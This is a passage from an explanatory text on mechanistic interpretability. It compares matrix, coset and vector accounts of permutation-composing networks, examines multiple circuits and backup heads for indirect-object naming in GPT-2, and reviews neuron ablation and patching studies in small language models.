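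Stander and colleagues looked at individual neurons in the same kind of network and noticed that each neuron's response to an input took only a few values, one for each coset of some subgroup. One of their neurons in effect checks whether the combined permutation moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The permutation that acts first moves this object to some place k. The object ends up in place 1 only if the other permutation moves place k to place 1. The neuron adds two numbers:

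| Place k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first permutation moves place 5 to k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| The other permutation moves k to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The sum is 0 exactly when the two places match, so a positive output means that the combined permutation does not move place 5 to place 1. ReLU sets negative sums to 0, so the network needs other neurons with the signs reversed. There are 25 pairs of starting and finishing places, and knowing whether a permutation moves the start to the finish in each pair is enough to identify it.

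Stander and colleagues argued that their account also explains most of the evidence for matrices. They proved, for example, that a network that counts the cosets shared by z and the correct answer can produce scores that correlate with the traces. They then tested the coset account with interventions on 128 networks. Everything went as they predicted, but Wu and colleagues later made the same changes to networks that add hours on a clock with 53 hours:

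| Intervention | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on the 53-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the tables for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Add noise averaging +1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.2% |

Replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the loss in both cases. Stander and colleagues had thought such a reduction was evidence specifically for cosets. But 53 is prime, so the clock's only subgroups are the whole clock and the hour 0, and sorting by their cosets doesn't help. If a network that can't be using the coset algorithm passes the same tests, passing them is weak evidence for that algorithm.

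*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks trained on clock addition use approximate cosets, which play the same role as exact ones. If so, the interventions may have given similar results because the mechanisms are similar. That would support a looser version of the coset account, but the interventions still wouldn't show that a network sorts permutations into exact cosets.

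### The vectors that both accounts missed

Wu and colleagues found that the networks learn small sets of vectors that the representation's matrices permute. For the triangle, these are the three vectors from the centre to the corners, because every symmetry moves each corner to a corner. For the standard representation of S5, they are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

A complete circuit has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, b and b′. It also has a fixed direction, which we can call "up", so every vector has a height along it. The neuron for b and b′ takes the height of the vector that one input moves onto b and subtracts the height of the vector that the other input moves b′ onto. Stander and colleagues' example neuron fits this pattern, with heights of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Their account did not explain why a neuron has those values rather than others that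 also cancel, or how its values relate to those of other neurons.

When we add up all the neurons, the score of an answer z depends only on its error, which is whatever permutation remains if we undo the first input, apply z and then undo the other input. Nothing remains if z is correct. The score is

−Σ (b · e(b′)) × ReLU(height of b − height of b′),

where the sum runs over all pairs and e(b′) is the vector to which the error moves b′. The dot measures how closely two vectors point the same way.

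We can work this out for the triangle with heights of 1, 0 and −1. The dot product is 1 for an arrow with itself and −½ for two different arrows. For the correct answer, the pairs with a positive height difference contribute ½ × (1 + 2 + 1) = 2. Any error moves at least one corner up, because corners can't move down unless others move up. Each upward move lowers the score by 1.5 times the rise.

| Error | Score | Trace of the error's matrix |
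|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Swap top and middle | 0.5 | 0 |
| Swap middle and bottom | 0.5 | 0 |
| Swap top and bottom | −1 | 0 |
| Either rotation | −1 | −1 |

The correct answer gets the highest score, and the traces explain 80% of the variance in these scores. But the matrix account predicts the same score for all three swaps, and this circuit gives them different scores. Somebody who measured only the correlation would miss this and see strong support for the matrix account.

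The vectors also explain a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. S5 has two irreducible representations with 4×4 matrices, and over 50 training runs the networks learned the standard one much more often. The standard representation's smallest set has 5 vectors, so a complete circuit needs 5² = 25 neurons. The other representation needs at least 10 vectors and therefore 100 neurons. The networks seem more likely to learn representations whose circuits need fewer neurons.

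### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts using a test from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which introduced the test on small networks that pick the largest number in a list. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying every input.

They turn the explanation into a program that receives the network's weights and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The program must never return too high a number, even if the explanation is false. For the vector account, it works as follows:

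1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the margin by which the correct answer beats every other answer in the idealised network. The margin is the same for all inputs, because the score depends only on the error, so one run is enough.
3. For each input, it calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must get all of these right.

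A program that always returns 0% gives a valid but useless bound. Trying all 14,400 inputs gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding. An explanation does better on this test if it gives a bound close to the true accuracy in less time than trying every input.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. The vector account gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of them. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. This saving is small, but it would grow with the size of the group. With the same number of neurons, doubling the number of group members makes trying every input about eight times slower and the program about four times slower. These times don't include finding the vectors in each network.

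Neither earlier account alone yielded a non-trivial bound. The coset program returned a bound of 0% for every network. Its idealised networks favoured the correct answers, but by less than the maximum difference the program allowed between them and the real networks. The matrix account doesn't specify how the ReLU neurons multiply the matrices, which is the step a proof would need to shorten.

A bound of 0% doesn't show that an explanation is false, and it is much weaker evidence than a good bound. The result depends on how someone translates the informal account into a program, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their coset program may have been needlessly pessimistic. It also depends on what one tries to prove, since the same methods failed to give meaningful bounds on the loss, even for the vector account.

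### Networks that the vector account does not fit

The average bound from the vector account was only 50.4%, because the bound was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not work as the account describes. Some had no single "up" direction for all their neurons. These networks had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution. Others lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors, and Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum from a sample of its terms.

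Of the 100 networks, 45 departed from the account in one of these ways. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7%, but Wu and colleagues chose the criteria for sorting the networks after looking at the failures. The account didn't fit 48% of the networks for permutations of four objects and 78% of those for even permutations of five objects.

Wu and colleagues' description of how networks of this kind multiply permutations therefore fits many of them, but not all. Others trained on the same examples from different random starting weights do something that nobody has fully explained. This variation between networks is different from having several explanations of one network.

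Some of the structure does seem general. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation. They also prove that each of the neuron's weight matrices is built from just two vectors, as Wu and colleagues had observed. The proof covers networks that square their inputs instead of applying ReLU, and that see every pair during training. It doesn't show that the neurons together form a complete circuit. The representations a network learns also vary with its random starting point, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists predicting them as an open problem.

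### Whether the accounts were rivals

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use this dispute as their opening example of two apparently valid explanations that are "mutually inconsistent". They recommend compact proofs as a promising way of choosing between explanations, because such proofs take account of several qualities that make an explanation good. (Jaburi is also one of the authors of the vector account.)

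The two accounts contain different kinds of claims, only some of which conflict. Chughtai and colleagues observed that each neuron's response is a weighted sum of the entries of one representation's matrices. Stander and colleagues observed that the response is constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues found both properties in all the networks they examined. They also prove that a response to one input has both properties exactly when it has the vector form, meaning that it equals the height of some vector after a permutation moves it. The two accounts therefore each gave a partial description of the same structure in single neurons.

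The explanations conflicted over how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues claimed that the network multiplies matrices and takes a trace, while Stander and colleagues denied that it multiplies matrices, except for the sign. More observations of single neurons could not have settled the disagreement. Wu and colleagues made progress by working out how the neurons' weights fit together.

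Two different explanations could still yield equally good proofs. Wu and colleagues also describe their circuit as a flat boundary that separates the matrix for "no error" from all the others, but this is the same formula, so it would give the same bound. Substantively different explanations would be less likely to do equally well. This method gives a tight bound only if the idealised network's weights are close to the real ones, so two idealised networks that both succeed must also be close to each other. This makes the test stricter than comparing outputs, a test that 85 circuits passed in the XOR case. But one explanation might give a tighter bound and another a faster proof, and the test doesn't determine which matters more.

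Sun and Toneva count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, the matrix and coset accounts are not equivalent, even as descriptions of neurons. A neuron that responded with the trace of a 4×4 matrix from the standard representation would fit the matrix description but would not be constant on the cosets of any useful subgroup. A neuron could also be constant on cosets while mixing several representations. Both descriptions fit the networks that training produced, but other networks could fit only one of them.

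Sun and Toneva also have a method for comparing two networks without first explaining either. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether its activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If they can't tell the difference, the networks probably share an interpretation. They tried this on 600 networks, built from six hand-written algorithms, that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, pairs of networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01.

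This method could help with the networks that the vector account doesn't fit, by showing whether they share another mechanism. But it measures resemblance by how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's, so two networks that use different representations of S5 would probably look unrelated, even if Wu and colleagues' explanation fits both exactly. Whether they count as having the same interpretation depends on whether the choice of representation is part of the algorithm or a detail of its implementation. Sun and Toneva accept that an interpretation is always relative to a chosen level of abstraction, but their method doesn't determine which level to use.

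## Many separate circuits for one language task in GPT-2

The networks in the last two cases each did one thing, and researchers could run them on every possible input. Nobody can do that with a language model, so researchers choose a narrow behaviour and look for the part of the model that produces it. Most often, they choose completing a sentence with the right name. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

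### The circuit for naming the indirect object

GPT-2 small keeps a running total, a long list of numbers, for each word in the text. Twelve layers add to these totals in turn, and the final totals determine a score for every possible next word. Each layer contains twelve attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each word separately. Any component can use what earlier components have added, and researchers call each such link an edge. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) counts 32,491 edges in the model.

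Over 100,000 test sentences, the model gave "Mary" a higher score than "John", or the equivalent for other names, 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two scores was 3.56. According to Wang and colleagues, the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Three groups of heads do most of this:

1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before and record where.
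2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn the next group of heads away from "John".
3. Name mover heads read from the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score.

The full circuit has 26 heads. To test it, Wang and colleagues left the MLPs alone and replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the gap between the scores.

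Two of the 26 heads, the negative name movers, read from the same name as the name movers but lower the right answer's score, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. One of them is head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10).

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once. To their surprise, the gap shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over. They identified eight of these backup heads, most of which do little to move names in an ordinary run.

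As with the lamp and its backup relay, a but-for test suggests that the name movers hardly matter, even though they produce the answer. Mueller (2024) includes this weakness in a broader criticism of counterfactual methods, discussed in the next case.

Wang and colleagues responded with a stricter test, completeness, which requires an explanation to keep matching the model whichever of the explanation's heads we remove from both. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits and succeeds if either one does. An explanation that includes only the first circuit gives all the right outputs, but it fails this test, because removing that circuit from both leaves the explanation with nothing while the model still succeeds. Wang and colleagues' own explanation did well when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found mismatches of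 up to 3.09, or 87% of the original gap, so the 26 heads are not a complete account.

Their test of whether a head belongs in the circuit also allows for backups. A head passes if removing it makes a difference once some other set of heads has been removed. In the parallel lamp, opening switch A turns the lamp off once B is open, and vice versa, so both switches pass, as they do under the older Halpern–Pearl definitions.

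Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a model with 7 billion weights trained without dropout. They gave it prompts about facts, such as which sport a baseball player played. They measured each layer's importance by how much it directly added to the score of the model's preferred answer, and also by how much that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt.

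For most prompts and layers, the second number was smaller than the first, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since replacing a layer's output also disrupts the layers that depend on it. In one example, the researchers ablated the attention heads in layer 18, and those in layer 20 then contributed more than before. They named this after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, lowered it less after the ablation. This also hides the effect of the missing layer, but through a weaker opposing influence rather than a backup taking over.

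Layers in newer models often counteract each other. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer just added, even without ablation. The more the previous layer adds, the more the next one reverses. Ablating a layer in such a model should therefore also reduce the next layer's correction. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so its backup heads need a different explanation.

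### Searching for a second circuit

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* claims that GPT-2 has many circuits for naming the indirect object, each able to do the task alone. This is a stronger claim than that GPT-2 has backups, because a backup works only after something else fails, while these circuits are all present in ordinary runs.

The search for these circuits does not change the model's weights. It gives every edge an adjustable probability of being kept, runs the model with a random selection of edges, and sets every deleted edge's contribution to zero. It then adjusts the probabilities to reduce a penalty that rises if the kept edges do the task badly, if there are many of them, or if the deleted edges could do the task on their own. The paper calls a circuit that works in isolation like this a sheaf.

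Once the search has found one circuit, the researchers run it again with a fourth penalty,

(1/N) × the sum of p(e) over the edges e in the first circuit,

where N is the number of edges in the model and p(e) is the probability of keeping edge e. Suppose edges 1 and 2 carry the same information, and the first circuit used edge 1. In the second search, either edge would do the job, but only edge 1 incurs the overlap penalty, so the search moves to edge 2. If nothing can replace edge 1, dropping it makes the task penalty worse, and the search keeps it unless the overlap penalty is very heavy.

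The researchers found two circuits, A and B, that both chose the right name on 100% of the test sentences. Circuit A has 1,158 edges and B has 1,289. They share 96 edges, which is 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that appear in either. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. The results were similar for other tasks:

| Task | Example | Accuracy of the two circuits | Edges in common |
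|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a pronoun | "Margaret is describing" → "herself" | 96.0% and 95.3% | 6.2% |
| Singular or plural noun | "This woman sees these" → "eyes" | 100% and 96.2% | 5.8% |
| Python documentation | name the next parameter of a function | 98.9% and 100% | 11.0% |

The circuits use many of the same components but connect them differently. For the indirect-object task, 64% of the components that appear in at least one circuit appear in both. This overlap is not much more than expected by chance, since each circuit includes about 70% of all components.

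Circuits A and B do not work independently in the model. When the researchers deleted all of A's edges and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Deleting B had the same effect, so the edges left after deleting either circuit cannot do the task on their own. But deleting A removes only 96 of B's edges. If B were independent of A, the model would still name the right person. Either B needs some of the 96 edges it shares with A, or the roughly 30,000 edges outside both circuits interfere with what is left of B.

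### Edges that belong to every circuit

An edge is strictly necessary for a behaviour if it belongs to every adequate circuit. Finding more circuits can only shorten the list of candidate edges, since a new circuit may lack an edge that all the earlier ones had.

The researchers therefore repeated the search until they had 20 circuits for the indirect-object task, with an average of 929 edges and an average accuracy of 99.6%. The first two circuits shared 213 edges, the first three shared 105, and the first ten shared 25. The number fell to 11 by the sixteenth circuit and stayed there. Together, the 20 circuits used 7,382 distinct edges. Without the overlap penalty, 20 searches from different random starting points found circuits with 20 edges in common.

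*All Circuits Lead to Rome* treats this tiny intersection as evidence that the circuits have no common core. But three random circuits of this size would share fewer than one edge on average, and 20 would almost certainly share none. The 11 shared edges are also enough for the model to output the right name more than 90% of the time when every other edge is set to zero. Much of what differs between the circuits may therefore contribute little, a possibility the paper also mentions.

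### A chain of three edges

The researchers then tried every subset of the 11 edges and found a set of three that reaches 86.7% accuracy on its own. These edges run from the input to the MLP in the first layer, from that MLP to head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output.

The wiring suggests how such a small circuit can work. Some of an attention head's inputs determine which words it reads from, and another determines what it copies from them. The second edge supplies only what head 10.7 copies. With its other inputs at zero, the head should read equally from every word. It lowers the score of names it reads, and "John" occurs twice while "Mary" occurs once, so John's score should fall further, leaving Mary ahead.

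If this is right, the three edges only count names, and GPT-2 must do more than that. Wang and colleagues also tried passages in which both names occur twice, for example by adding a sentence about Mary's day before the one in which John gives something away. Counting gives a tie here, but GPT-2 still gave the right name the higher score 77% of the time. Head 10.7 can also produce the right answer, "Mary", in isolation, but in an ordinary run of the intact model it reads mainly from that name and lowers its score.

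The researchers also cut the three edges in the full model, leaving all the others in place:

| Edges cut | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

No single edge passes the but-for test, because the model can still do the task without any one of the three. It fails when any two are removed, so under Halpern's 2015 definition each pair would count as a cause, and each edge as part of one.

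This is a strange result for a chain. In the series lamp, opening one switch turns the lamp off, and opening the other makes no further difference. In GPT-2, cutting one edge has almost no effect, so information must have other routes around it. The MLP, for example, also receives information from the attention heads in the first layer. It is less clear why a second cut does so much damage. Once we cut the link from head 10.7 to the output, what the head receives from the MLP should matter less, since it can now affect the answer only through a few later components. And since head 10.7 usually lowers Mary's score, disconnecting it should help her. The accuracies alone don't explain this, and somebody should repeat the experiment before relying on it.

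An accuracy of 31% is also well below the 50% or so that the model would get by guessing if it had lost the information about who gave the drink. The model therefore still distinguished the two names but tended to choose the wrong one.

The three edges appear in all 20 small circuits, but whether any of them is strictly necessary depends on whether an adequate circuit has to be small. The whole model minus one of these edges is also a circuit with at least 99.8% accuracy, so accuracy alone makes none of the three necessary. When the researchers barred the search from using any of the three, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. A small circuit for the whole task therefore seems to need at least one of them, just as the parallel lamp needs at least one closed switch.

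### Splitting the task into two templates

The test sentences follow two templates. In one, the answer is the first name mentioned, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". In the other, it is the second name, as in "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The researchers searched for a circuit for each template separately and again barred the three edges. This time they found circuits that did the task well with under 3.5% of the model's edges. They concluded that the core seems indispensable only because people treat two tasks as one.

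Splitting the task could have this effect for a simpler reason, which is that a circuit then has fewer sentences to get right. If the answer is always the first name, a circuit can output the first name regardless of who gave the drink. It will be right on every sentence of that template and wrong on every sentence of the other. If the task were narrowed to a single sentence whose answer is "Mary", a circuit that always answered "Mary" would pass. A circuit that gets all the sentences right also gets each template right, but the reverse isn't true. Narrowing the set of inputs therefore lets in more circuits, and the list of edges they all share can only stay the same or get shorter.

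The three edges may therefore be needed for choosing between names in general, even though neither template needs them. The split would still be informative if GPT-2 handled the templates differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced a circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fell into families that partly followed the templates. They also found that a name mover head can carry different signals in different templates while keeping the same general role. These findings support the idea that GPT-2 handles the templates somewhat differently, but they don't show that the two templates are separate tasks.

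### Why there might be so many circuits

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also argues on theoretical grounds that a large model should have many circuits for a task. Components add their outputs to running totals, so a circuit's effect is roughly the sum of its edges' contributions. Two circuits with nearly the same sum will produce nearly the same answer. As a model grows, the number of possible circuits increases much faster than the number of distinguishable sums, so some circuits must have nearly the same sum.

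There are 184,756 ways to choose a circuit of 10 edges from 20. If we can distinguish only 1,000 outputs, at least 185 of these circuits must produce the same one, because 184 circuits per output would account for only 184,000.

Circuits in the same bin may still be very similar. Any choice of 10 edges has 100 others that differ from it by a single swap, so a bin of 185 must contain two circuits that differ by at least two swaps, but these might still share 8 of their 10 edges. A bin must hold more than 60,626 circuits to guarantee a pair that shares no more than half its edges, and a bin that large is certain to exist only if there are three bins or fewer. The proof therefore requires the average bin to hold more circuits than could all overlap heavily with one another.

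That condition is hard to meet because the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of test sentences. The proof treats each attention head and each MLP as one edge, so GPT-2 small has only 156 edges and fewer than 10^47 circuits. If each sentence's score could take ten distinguishable values, 47 sentences would give 10^47 bins. Many circuits might still share a bin, since the real outputs probably fill only a small fraction of the bins, but the counting argument would no longer guarantee it.

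The argument also makes three assumptions:

- Deleting an edge simply removes its contribution. This ignores the steps between layers that rescale the running totals.
- An edge contributes the same amount whichever other edges are present.
- The full model's preferred answer leads by some margin, and each circuit's scores stay within half that margin of the full model's.

The second assumption is doubtful. Wu and Barez note that the effect of corrupting two edges together is not the sum of their separate effects. The three-edge chain also fits the assumption poorly, because the second cut reduces accuracy by more than two-thirds and the third then hardly changes it.

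The third assumption is a bigger problem. The counting argument shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and they could agree on a wrong answer. Most random selections of edges presumably produce nonsense, and many will produce similar nonsense. We can conclude that two matching circuits both do the task only if we know they are close to the full model, and the proof simply assumes this. The argument makes it plausible that a model has several good circuits, but the evidence that GPT-2 has them comes from the searches.

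### How the test affects the number of circuits

Setting deleted edges to zero puts the model in states that don't occur in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues replaced outputs with averages because later components may depend on an earlier one's average output. The case for zeros is that average or patched values still carry information, so a circuit might pass only with help from edges that it leaves out. Zeros test whether a circuit can do the task unaided, while averages test whether it distinguishes Mary from John when the rest of the model supplies the usual background.

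The choice between patched values and zeros affects how much circuits vary. Another search method, ACDC, checks edges one at a time and deletes those whose removal barely changes the output. Between runs, the researchers changed only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. With patched values, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in every run. With zeros, they averaged 2,195 edges, but only 302 appeared in every run.

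Accuracy is also a coarse measure. A circuit scores 100% if it always ranks "Mary" above "John", even if it ranks "banana" above both, so it can pass without ever producing the right name. Permissive tests can accept almost any explanation. In a later case, researchers matched algorithms for this same task to untrained networks.

The researchers also used a third method, Edge Pruning, to find circuits that chose the right name, and the least similar pair had an overlap of 0.064. When they instead looked for circuits that matched the full model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap rose to 0.340. For the Python task, it rose from 0.109 to 0.344. Edge Pruning uses patched values, so zeros can't be the only reason why circuits differ. Much of the variety comes from requiring only the right name.

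*All Circuits Lead to Rome* interprets the higher overlap differently. A circuit that must match every probability has to keep edges for general language use, and these could make the circuits look alike even if they choose names in different ways. This is possible, and an overlap of 0.340 still leaves about two-thirds of the edges unshared. But a circuit that only ranks two names correctly explains much less of what GPT-2 does than one that matches every probability.

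Some of the remaining variety may come from the search methods. Wu and Barez found that a search on one indirect-object sentence could fail to find a good small circuit, while searches on its paraphrases found circuits that worked for the original sentence. They attribute this to noise in the scores that rank the edges. Other searches give more consistent results. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for circuits that predict whether a person or a thing comes next, as in "The bridge was inspected by the". In GPT-2 and three newer models, searches on three different samples of sentences gave circuits with overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0. However, these searches did not penalise overlap, and a search can return the same circuit every time even when others exist. In the indirect-object task, the penalty cut the overlap between two circuits from 18.5%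 to 4.1%.

Circuits with different edges may also carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and should output D. The researchers searched for circuits separately on common and rare words in five models and found different edges each time. But the edges specific to one kind of word also helped with the others, and a core common to most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance in all but the smallest model. Activations from runs on common words could replace those from runs on rare words. As a check, the researchers ran the same tests on small models trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and correctly found that the two rules used different mechanisms.

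As with the copying circuits, a few shared edges account for most of the indirect-object circuits' performance, so many of these circuits are probably versions of one mechanism. To show that two of them are competing explanations, researchers would need to find an intervention on GPT-2 for which the two predict different results, like the interchange intervention that distinguished the two readings of the small XOR network.

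## Which neurons a language model's answer depends on

An MLP in a language model contains thousands of neurons, and researchers can change a few of them instead of whole attention heads or layers. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that most neurons have one main job that people can understand. Goodfire's best-known example is a riddle about *The Lion King*, a film in which the lion Scar kills the father of the hero, Simba. The model Qwen3-32B correctly answers "Scar". Goodfire used a graph of estimated influences on this answer to pick out a "Lion King" group of 18 neurons. When it removed them, the model answered "Simba".

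When Goodfire removed the 18 neurons, the model gave "Scar" a probability of 24%. When it removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability was 91% (figures discussed in Yavuz 2026, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*). The answer therefore depends on the group in some way. But the demonstration doesn't show whether all 18 neurons must be removed to change the answer, or whether removing other neurons would have the same effect. Goodfire also didn't report what it replaced the neurons' activations with, and the choice of replacement can change the result completely.

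### Choosing what to compare a neuron with

Counterfactual dependence is simple to test for a closed switch, which can differ in only one way, by being open. A neuron can output any number, so the claim that an answer depends on a neuron is incomplete until somebody specifies the other number. Researchers commonly use four:

| New value | What the test asks |
|---|---|
| Zero | Does the answer depend on the neuron being active at all? |
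| Mean (the neuron's average over many prompts) | Does it depend on how the neuron's activation here differs from its usual one? |
| Resampled (its value on some other prompt) | Does it depend on anything that varies between prompts? |
| Patched (its value on a prompt chosen for the purpose) | Does it depend on the difference between these two prompts? |

Each replacement value has drawbacks. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) notes that researchers generally consider zero unprincipled unless it is a component's default value. The mean may be a value that never occurs. For example, if two neurons' activations always lie on a circle, their mean is at its centre. A value patched in from another prompt does occur, but the result then depends on the chosen prompt. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, notes that this prompt "essentially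 defines the task". Some of its prompts changed which letter was correct and others changed which content was correct, and these test for different things.

### Neurons that matter to every question equally

In a first study, Yavuz gave the model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". The margin is the score of the correct letter minus the score of the other. Yavuz selected the 12 neurons whose removal seemed to lower the margin most, then zeroed each of their 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, including the empty one.

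Zeroing all 12 neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The effect of a subset was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' separate effects. Zeroing the group had similar effects on rephrased questions and lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. These results are consistent with the neurons storing what the model knows about capitals.

Yavuz then gave the 12 neurons the values they have on other capital questions. The margin changed by about 1% or less, whether or not the other question had the same correct letter. Using the neurons' average values over other capital questions made no difference either.

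The tests give different results because each of these neurons has almost the same activation on every question. The typical activation was 2.53, and it usually varied by only 0.12 between questions. Zeroing such a neuron changes its activation by 2.53, but resampling it, which substitutes its value from another question, changes it by about 0.12, or 5% as much. If the margin changes in proportion, and zeroing a group of neurons lowers it by 27%, resampling that group should shift it by only about 1%.

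Zeroing shows that the model needs this steady signal to prefer the right letter as strongly as it does. Resampling gives no evidence that the signal carries information about which city is the capital or which letter is correct. The signal also can't be a constant push towards one letter, because zeroing it would then raise the margin whenever the other letter was right. More likely, later parts of the model need it to use information they get from elsewhere. If so, the signal doesn't explain why the model prefers one letter over the other.

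The random neurons were a weak control, since most neurons have little effect on a given answer. A larger effect than theirs shows that the group influences the answer, but not that its influence is specific to the question. The group's effect on new questions does not confirm that it is specific either, because a signal that is the same for every question would also have that effect.

### Making a model stop at the first step

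Yavuz's second study is closer to Goodfire's. It uses two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step goes from the film to Simba, and the second from Simba to Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 of these questions and tested them on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The models could answer nearly all the individual steps but only about half of the full questions. For each model, Yavuz kept the 10 or 11 questions it answered correctly with a large enough margin, meaning the score of the right answer minus the score of the intermediate one.

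Yavuz ran the model on only the first step of each question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and copied the activations of 12 selected neurons into a run on the full question. The intermediate answer then scored higher than the correct one for 10 of 11 questions in Qwen, 10 of 11 in Llama and 8 of 10 in Gemma. The models output "Simba" instead of "Scar", and "France" when asked for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

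Because this test compares the neurons' activations with those they have when the right answer is "Simba", it can remove support for "Scar" and add support for "Simba" at once. Typically, the right answer's score fell by 3.7 and the intermediate answer's rose by 4.1. When Yavuz used activations from an unrelated two-step question, the margin between the two scores still fell by about half as much. Much of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the right answer, which doesn't require any information about Simba.

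Still, these neurons are more specific than the ones in the first study. Patching them reduced the margin by 150% to 190% on their original questions, where a drop of more than 100% flips the answer, and the effects were similar when Yavuz rephrased those questions. Patching the same neurons in other two-step questions reduced the margin by only 9% to 18%.

Yavuz also selected 12 neurons for each question by how much zeroing them lowered the margin. For some questions, such as the one about the Eiffel Tower, zeroing these neurons also made Qwen3-1.7B give the intermediate answer. But when asked what language people speak in the country whose capital is Madrid, the model still answered "Spanish" with its selected neurons zeroed. When asked in which country the painter of the Mona Lisa was born, it answered "France" instead of the right answer, Italy, or the intermediate one, Leonardo. Whether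 the model stops at the first step can therefore depend on which neurons are selected and what replaces their activations. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons, and these results don't refute the original demonstration.

### How few neurons can change the answer

Yavuz again tested all 4,096 subsets for each question. Usually, a few of the 12 neurons were enough to flip the answer, and often two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so:

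| Model | Smallest subset for the Lion King question | Smallest subsets across all questions | Questions with disjoint flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 neurons | 1 to 6 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 neurons | 1 to 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7 neurons | 1 to 7 | 7 of 8 |

The last two columns exclude questions where even the full group did not flip the answer. In Llama and Gemma, the Lion King question can't have disjoint subsets, because each subset would need at least seven of the 12 neurons.

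Disjoint subsets of neurons are more like switches wired in series than in parallel, because changing either subset alone is enough to lose the right answer. The answer depends on both, so an account of one subset's role and an account of the other's can both be true. They would conflict only if each were meant as a complete list of what the answer depends on.

Disjoint subsets were rarer when the model was confident. Yavuz pooled the 28 cases in which the full group flipped the answer. Disjoint subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. (A margin of 4 means that the model considers the right answer about 55 times as probable as the intermediate one.)

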